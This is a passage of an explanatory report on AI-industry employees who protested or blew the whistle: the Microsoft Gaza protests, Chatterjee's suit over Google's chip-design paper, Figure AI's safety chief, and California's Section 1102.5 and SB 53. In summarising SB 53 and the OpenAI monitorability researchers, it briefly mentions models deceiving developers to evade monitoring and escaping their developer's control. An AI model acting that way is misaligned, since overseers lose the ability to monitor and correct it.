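In May 2024 Microsoft employees started a petition asking the company to end its contracts with Israel for Azure, its cloud computing platform. That October two of the campaign's organisers, Abdo Mohamed and Hossam Nasr, held a vigil at Microsoft's headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and the company dismissed them. Fortune (2025) describes the vigil as an unauthorised lunchtime event.

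Microsoft explained its general rule the following February, after security staff led protesting employees out of a meeting with its chief executive, Satya Nadella. It said employees had many ways to be heard but must not cause "a business disruption".

On 26 August 2025, police arrested seven protesters who had occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Two of them, Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli, still worked for the company, and the others were former employees and outsiders. Microsoft dismissed Hattle and Fameli by voicemail the next day, according to their campaign group, No Azure for Apartheid. Singh reported for Reuters that the company cited "serious breaches" of its policies and a "break-in at the executive offices".

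A day later the group announced that Microsoft had also dismissed Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan, making four dismissals in total, according to The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel*. Microsoft said that protests on its premises had created "significant safety concerns". Jaradat had also sent a mass email to colleagues criticising the company's position on Gaza. RTTNews' *Microsoft Fires Two More Employees Over Protests Against Israeli Military Contracts* (2025) adds that the email got round the company's restrictions on certain words related to Palestine. It is unclear how much the email contributed to her dismissal.

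The only known labour-board outcome favoured Microsoft. In a memorandum dated 10 July 2026, lawyers in the NLRB's Division of Advice concluded that the company had lawfully dismissed two organisers of a Gaza protest, apparently Mohamed and Nasr. According to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest?* (2026), the lawyers thought the protest had too little to do with working conditions for federal labour law to protect it. They cited an earlier decision that the law did not protect employees who pressed a dance organisation to serve its community better.

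The NLRB lawyers also found too little evidence of pretext. They saw no sign that Microsoft had been hostile to the earlier petition, and it had previously disciplined employees only for posts that the law did not protect. They therefore advised the regional office to dismiss the complaint unless the workers withdrew it. Their memorandum is legal advice on whether to pursue a case, not a ruling by the board after a hearing, and it does not cover the four dismissals of 2025. But its reasoning is discouraging for the Google protesters, who had also objected to what a customer might do with their employer's technology.

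The protesters were partly right about that technology. In May 2025 Microsoft said reviews had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza, according to The Monexus (2026). That summer The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing huge amounts of surveillance data on Azure. In September Microsoft told Israeli officials that this broke its terms of service and withdrew some services from the unit.

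The Real News Network's *Microsoft cancels Israeli spy unit access after revolt* argues that Microsoft would not have cancelled the unit's access without both the journalists and the protesters. The Nation (2025) gives the staff campaign even more credit, because earlier revelations about Microsoft's work for Israel had not changed what the company did. Both outlets sympathise with the protesters. The journalists' evidence was probably decisive, since Microsoft acted on the specific breach they had described, but more than a year of protest may have made the story harder to ignore. The campaign got much less than it wanted. According to Calcalist, it had demanded that Microsoft cut all ties with Israel and pay reparations to Palestinians.

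### Agreement, secrets and disruption

| Employees | Did the company share the concern? | Did they reveal business secrets? | Did they disrupt work? | What happened to their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Largely | None known | No | Still at Anthropic three weeks later |
| "Pacing the Frontier" signatories, 2026 | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI | No | No | No known dismissal for signing |
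| Google protesters, 2024 | No | None known | Google says yes, they say no | About 50 dismissed, by the protesters' count |
| Microsoft vigil organisers, 2024 | No | None known | Little, if at all | Two dismissed |
| Microsoft protesters, 2025 | No, though it later restricted some services | None known | Yes, at least in Smith's office | Four dismissed |

None of these employees is known to have revealed secrets, so disclosure can't explain why some lost their jobs and others did not. Hubinger came closest when he wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, but a competitor could not have used that information. Disclosure may still matter in other cases, such as Wang's.

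The employees who occupied offices also opposed their companies' contracts, so the effects of disruption and disagreement are difficult to separate. Google might have dismissed its protesters for either one. No employees staged a sit-in for a cause that management supported, so there is no such case for comparison.

The best evidence on this comes from employees who disagreed without disrupting anything, such as Jones, who asked Microsoft to withdraw a product. Alex Turner's case is the closest comparison with the Nimbus protests, because he too opposed a government contract at Google. He criticised the Pentagon deal publicly while still an employee, and he left by his own choice. Disruption therefore seems to carry a risk that disagreement alone does not, or at least to give a company a reason for dismissal that it can defend before a labour board. But Turner was an AI safety researcher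 at DeepMind, and Google may have been more reluctant to lose him than a cloud engineer.

The Microsoft vigil fits this explanation less well. A lunchtime gathering interferes with very little work, yet Microsoft fired two people over it. Microsoft could reply that they had broken its rules on events, even at lunchtime. But if "disruption" covers any event held without permission, managers can enforce the rule against causes they dislike and ignore it for others. The NLRB's lawyers found too little evidence that this had happened, but that doesn't show that it hadn't. The most useful evidence would be records of how Microsoft treated other unauthorised gatherings.

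The groups also differed in other ways, and it is unclear from these cases which differences mattered. The protesters threatened income from existing customers, while "Pacing the Frontier" put no current sales at risk. The war in Gaza divided colleagues far more bitterly than a request for better tools to slow AI development. Group size may also have mattered, since OpenAI could not have dismissed 330 signatories without damaging its research, whereas Microsoft could easily replace four employees.

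## Claims brought to court, and what whistleblower law covers

Employees who believe a company punished them for raising a concern can sue. Satrajit Chatterjee, whom Google fired in 2022, and Robert Gruendel, whom the robot maker Figure AI fired in 2025, both did. No court is known to have decided whether either is right, so the detailed allegations in their complaints remain untested.

### Chatterjee and the chip-design paper

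In April 2020 Google researchers released a paper on placing the large components of a computer chip, a job that can take engineers weeks. They reported that a program they had trained with reinforcement learning could produce "superhuman or comparable" layouts in under six hours. The journal *Nature* published a later version in June 2021. Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google, was a co-author.

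Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager with a doctorate in computer science, had to judge whether Google could sell the method. Chatterjee (2023) describes in *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* how his team compared it with simulated annealing, a much older technique. Annealing makes random changes to a layout, keeps the ones that help, and accepts some harmful ones to avoid getting stuck. In October 2020 he reported that annealing seemed to "reliably outperform" Google's method. A second study, in March 2021, found that the two methods performed similarly on most parts of a chip, but annealing was faster and did better on crowded parts. A member of the paper's team reproduced those results.

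Chatterjee's fraud allegation rests on a business deal rather than on the disappointing test itself. Google was discussing a cloud-computing deal worth about $120 million with a maker of chip-design software, which he calls "Company S". He told managers that presenting the method to this company as a breakthrough would be highly misleading, and later that Google was also misleading Alphabet's shareholders.

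Chatterjee's complaint quotes an email in which Anna Goldie, one of the paper's lead authors, suggested telling Company S only that Google did not want to turn the method into a product. The company would then "naturally assume" that the method didn't compare very favourably. Chatterjee treats this as proof that she was withholding information. The email is weaker evidence of fraud than he claims, because her suggestion would have lowered the company's expectations, and he wrote in 2021 that he and his manager had already given Company S the gist of their findings.

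In April 2021 Google gave Chatterjee a written warning, partly for "making uncredible claims of fraud and academic misconduct". The warning lowered his performance rating and made him ineligible for promotion that year. He and several colleagues then wrote a paper criticising the *Nature* results. On 23 March 2022 Google refused to publish it. Chatterjee said he would go to the chief executive and Alphabet's board, and Google fired him.

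The complaint dates Chatterjee's dismissal to 23 May, but Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023) puts it in March. March must be right, since he filed his suit on 6 May and describes a Google executive responding on 7 April to a leak that happened after Chatterjee had left.

### Google's answer and the question for the court

*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) gives the best account of Google's side. It quotes a Google investigator's sworn declaration that Chatterjee suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". It also reports that an independent committee at Google found that the experiments in his team's paper did not support its conclusions. Chatterjee objects that the committee's chair reported up to Dean.

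Both sides cite what appears to be the same comparison on 20 sections of a chip. Goldie and colleagues report that their method beat one commercial tool by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with the rest tied. According to Chatterjee, the 13 first places came from eight versions of the method, some adjusted for particular designs. He also says that the commercial tools ran on default settings and that about a third of one tool's runs failed. Both accounts could be accurate, in which case the result is weak evidence of how the tools compare when experts set up each one.

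Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Nature* investigated the paper, and in 2024 kept it and published an addendum. Google has used the method's layouts in several generations of its AI chips. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, found in 2023 that the method did not beat existing tools, but the paper's authors objected that the researchers had skipped pre-training, in which the program is trained on other chips first. The researchers included pre-training in a later study, and a commercial tool still produced shorter wiring on all three designs for which results are available.

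A court may not need to decide who is right about the chips, because California law protects an employee who had reasonable cause to believe that a law was being broken, even if the belief was mistaken. In its warning, Google gave Chatterjee's allegations of fraud as a reason for punishing him, and he says the company has admitted firing him for the same reason. Whereas Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI dispute the real reason for his dismissal, the dispute here is mainly over whether the stated reason was lawful, which depends on what Chatterjee knew when he alleged fraud.

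He denies telling the investigator that he had no evidence. His denial carries some weight because he verified the complaint under penalty of perjury. But he makes many of his most important allegations, including those about Google's motives, only "upon information and belief", which means he swears only that he believes them.

In July 2023 Judge Frederick Chung tentatively refused to dismiss the case. He found that Chatterjee had adequately supported his claim that Google fired him for refusing to take part in something illegal, according to The Star's *Fired Google AI engineer’s whistleblower lawsuit moves ahead* (2023). At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling doesn't show that they are. Chatterjee is seeking lost earnings and punitive damages. No later ruling, trial or settlement is publicly known.

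### Gruendel and the robots

Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which builds humanoid robots. He sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025), Gruendel had warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull". Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his allegation that the company rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to get a robot to market quickly.

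Figure dismissed its safety chief in September 2025, days after he made what his lawyers call his "most direct and documented safety complaints", as quoted in OODAloop's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*. The timing helps his case but isn't proof, because a safety chief who complains often will probably have complained shortly before any dismissal, whatever the reason.

The two explanations for his dismissal are more useful evidence. Gruendel alleges that when Figure dismissed him, it cited a vague change in business direction. After he sued, a spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false, according to KM Journal. Courts often treat a changing explanation as a sign of pretext. Figure could answer that managers sometimes give a departing employee a kinder reason than the true one. Performance reviews written before his complaints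 would help show which explanation is right.

Gruendel's central safety claim is easier to test than most in this field, because engineers can measure how hard a robot's arm strikes. If Figure's records show forces high enough to break a skull, his concern was reasonable, although a powerful machine may be safe behind a barrier. Such forces would not explain why the company dismissed him. He has asked for a jury trial, and no ruling on the merits is publicly known.

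### A brief in someone else's lawsuit

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Steven Adler, asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's suit as amici curiae, or "friends of the court", people outside a dispute who give the judge information or arguments. They were not claiming that anyone had retaliated against them.

OpenAI was then planning a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control over the business. The former employees argued that this control was essential to the company's mission, and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. They knew firsthand what managers had told them when they were hired, but had no special knowledge of whether those assurances legally bound the company.

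OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would continue to exist and that the mission would stay the same. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The brief may have added to the pressure, but the attorneys general probably mattered more because they had legal authority over the nonprofit.

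This channel suited people who wanted to put their views on the public record without suing anyone. But they gave up some control, because Musk, who owned a competitor, had brought the case. Since they weren't parties, a verdict either way would not show whether they were right.

### What California law protects

Two California laws matter most for AI company insiders. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which Chatterjee quotes at length, covers employees in every industry. SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026 and added protections for some of the people who work on them.

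| | Section 1102.5 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees in general | Employees of advanced-model developers whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents" |
| Which concerns count | A violation of a statute, rule or regulation | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of SB 53's safety rules |
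| Who may receive the report | A government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem, or a public body holding an inquiry | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem |
| How sure the employee must be | Reasonable cause to believe it | Reasonable cause to believe it |

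The rules of proof are the same under both laws and favour the employee. The employee must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the penalty, even if it wasn't the main reason. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons independent of the report.

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few specified causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

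SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously within the company, provide monthly updates on each report, and pass the reports to directors every quarter. No court is publicly known to have interpreted the law's employee provisions, so how they apply to particular cases is partly a guess.

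### A letter to a regulator about harmful images

Shane Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission in March 2024 about Microsoft's image generator. Section 1102.5 was already in force and covers reports to government agencies such as the FTC, so if he worked in California, his choice of recipient would qualify.

Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and Jones complained that Microsoft was marketing the tool as suitable for everyone despite problems it knew about. If he reasonably believed that this deceived parents, section 1102.5 would probably protect his letter. The section doesn't protect a report that a product is merely bad, and ugly or sexualised pictures are not necessarily illegal, so it would help if he had told the regulator plainly that he suspected a violation.

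He would then need to show that Microsoft penalized him, and no penalty is known. The legal department's earlier demand that he delete a LinkedIn post would not clearly qualify, because he had addressed the post to OpenAI's board and the public, and neither is on the list of recipients. The same problem would arise if Microsoft had punished him only for giving his letters to CNBC.

SB 53 would not help him if he sent the same letter today. He tested the tool in his free time, so assessing critical safety incidents was apparently not part of his job, and the harm he described was far below the law's threshold. He also worked for a company based in Washington State, and California's law generally protects people who work in California. Washington's courts let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, but Microsoft didn't dismiss him.

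### A memo to directors about security

Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's directors his memo on weak security in 2023, and the company fired him in April 2024. Only section 1102.5 was in force at the time. The directors may count as people with authority over him, since they oversaw the whole company. The executives he had also shown the memo to almost certainly do.

His claim would probably fail because no law then specifically required an AI company to protect its model weights against foreign spies. He would have needed to connect the weakness he reported to an existing law, for instance by arguing that OpenAI had misled investors about its security, but he has not described the memo in those terms.

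The same memo would have a better chance under SB 53. A large developer's framework must now explain how it secures its unreleased model weights, so an employee who finds that the company isn't following its published framework can report a violation without predicting a disaster. Reporting the danger itself would be harder. Theft alone is not a catastrophic risk under the law, so the employee would have to explain how the stolen model could lead to one of the specified kinds of disaster.

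It is uncertain whether Aschenbrenner would have been a covered employee. His team studied how to control future AI systems, which is close to managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but information security was not its job. A member of OpenAI's security staff might also not qualify, because the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

SB 53 doesn't apply to his firing in 2024. If it did, and he cleared these hurdles, the rules of proof would help him a great deal. He says OpenAI told him that the memo was the reason he was fired and not just warned. If a court believed him, the memo would count as a contributing factor, and OpenAI would have to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him over the leaked document anyway.

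### Messages to an outside safety researcher

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers became public in October 2026, nine months after SB 53 took effect. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had exchanged messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher outside the company. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. The law counts it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, so the two have a good argument that they were covered employees.

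The messages themselves fail the next requirement for protection, because neither law lists outside researchers among the permitted recipients. Greenblatt understood the subject better than most officials and was working for METR on an inquiry OpenAI had agreed to, but neither fact changes this. METR is a private organisation and had no authority over OpenAI's employees. The messages would be unprotected whether or not they contained secrets. If they contained none, OpenAI may have treated the two men unfairly without breaking either law.

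They might do better to rely on what they told people inside the company. Balesni says he discussed a proposal on monitorability with a board member and a senior executive, who are probably valid recipients. He would still have to show that he reported a specific danger or violation, and arguing for a better industry standard may not be enough. OpenAI would answer that it dismissed him for his outside contacts, and if it could prove this to the required standard, he would lose.

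Sending the same information to California's attorney general could have been protected, provided it disclosed a danger or violation that the law covers. SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to prevent such reports. The 20 House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, however, objected to the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers" for "sharing information with an outside AI safety group", in a passage quoted by Constantin. The promise they wanted from Sam Altman would therefore go further than present law. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher, faces another problem, since reading an executive's email is not a report to anyone.

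### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and the House has a matching bill. The act would apply nationwide and cover independent contractors as well as employees.

The bill protects reports of "AI violations", which include breaches of federal law and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It has no threshold of 50 casualties. It separately protects reports of security weaknesses that could let someone, including a foreign government, steal advanced AI technology. This provision fits Aschenbrenner's memo better than anything in SB 53.

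Under the bill, employees could report to their managers, regulators, the US attorney general or Congress. It would still not cover reports to an outside researcher, so it would not have protected the messages to Greenblatt. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain first to the Department of Labor and could go to court if it had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. An employer could not use a contract to make staff give up these rights or take their claims to private arbitration.

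The Senate bill went to the committee that handles labour matters. Neither chamber is known to have voted on it, and it will lapse unless both pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

### New York City's proposal to pay whistleblowers

Julie Menin's bill would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies part of the fines or penalties recovered. The New York City Council considered the bill at the October hearing where Jacob Coxon testified, but is not known to have passed it.

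Even with legal protection from retaliation, an employee who wins a lawsuit years after being fired may struggle to find another job in a small industry. Paying whistleblowers a share of a large fine could make up for some of that loss. US securities regulators have offered such rewards for years, and pay between 10 and 30 percent of what they collect in cases worth more than $1 million.

The reward would be worth little without rules that companies could be fined for breaking. Another bill in the package would require third-party validation of some AI systems before companies deploy them in the city, according to The Business Times, and breaking such a rule could lead to fines. But a reward could tempt employees to wait until a violation was serious enough to bring a large fine, or to go to the city before giving the company a chance to fix the problem.

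### Whether protection would shelter leaks

Companies have good reason to worry about broad whistleblower protection. An AI model's design may be worth billions of dollars, and almost any technical detail has some relevance to safety. If an employee could disclose such details to anyone and call it a safety warning, a company would struggle to discipline someone who had given its secrets to a competitor.

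These laws protect disclosure only to certain recipients. California's attorney general is not a competitor of the AI companies, and a competitor could not simply request covered employees' reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. Section 1102.5 has an explicit exception that lets employers act against people who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

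These limits answer most of the objection, but not all of it, because the federal immunity covers only suspected violations of law. An employee who sent the attorney general technical details of a lawful but dangerous system might be protected from dismissal under SB 53 and still worry about a trade secrets claim.

The objection is stronger against protecting disclosures to outside safety researchers, who may move to a rival company or publish what they learn. Legislators could reduce that risk by naming a few independent organisations that employees may disclose to and binding them to secrecy, much as the Right to Warn letter proposed in 2024. Employees would have someone technically competent to consult, and companies would know in advance who might receive their secrets. But someone would have to choose the organisations, and they would need to be independent of the companies.
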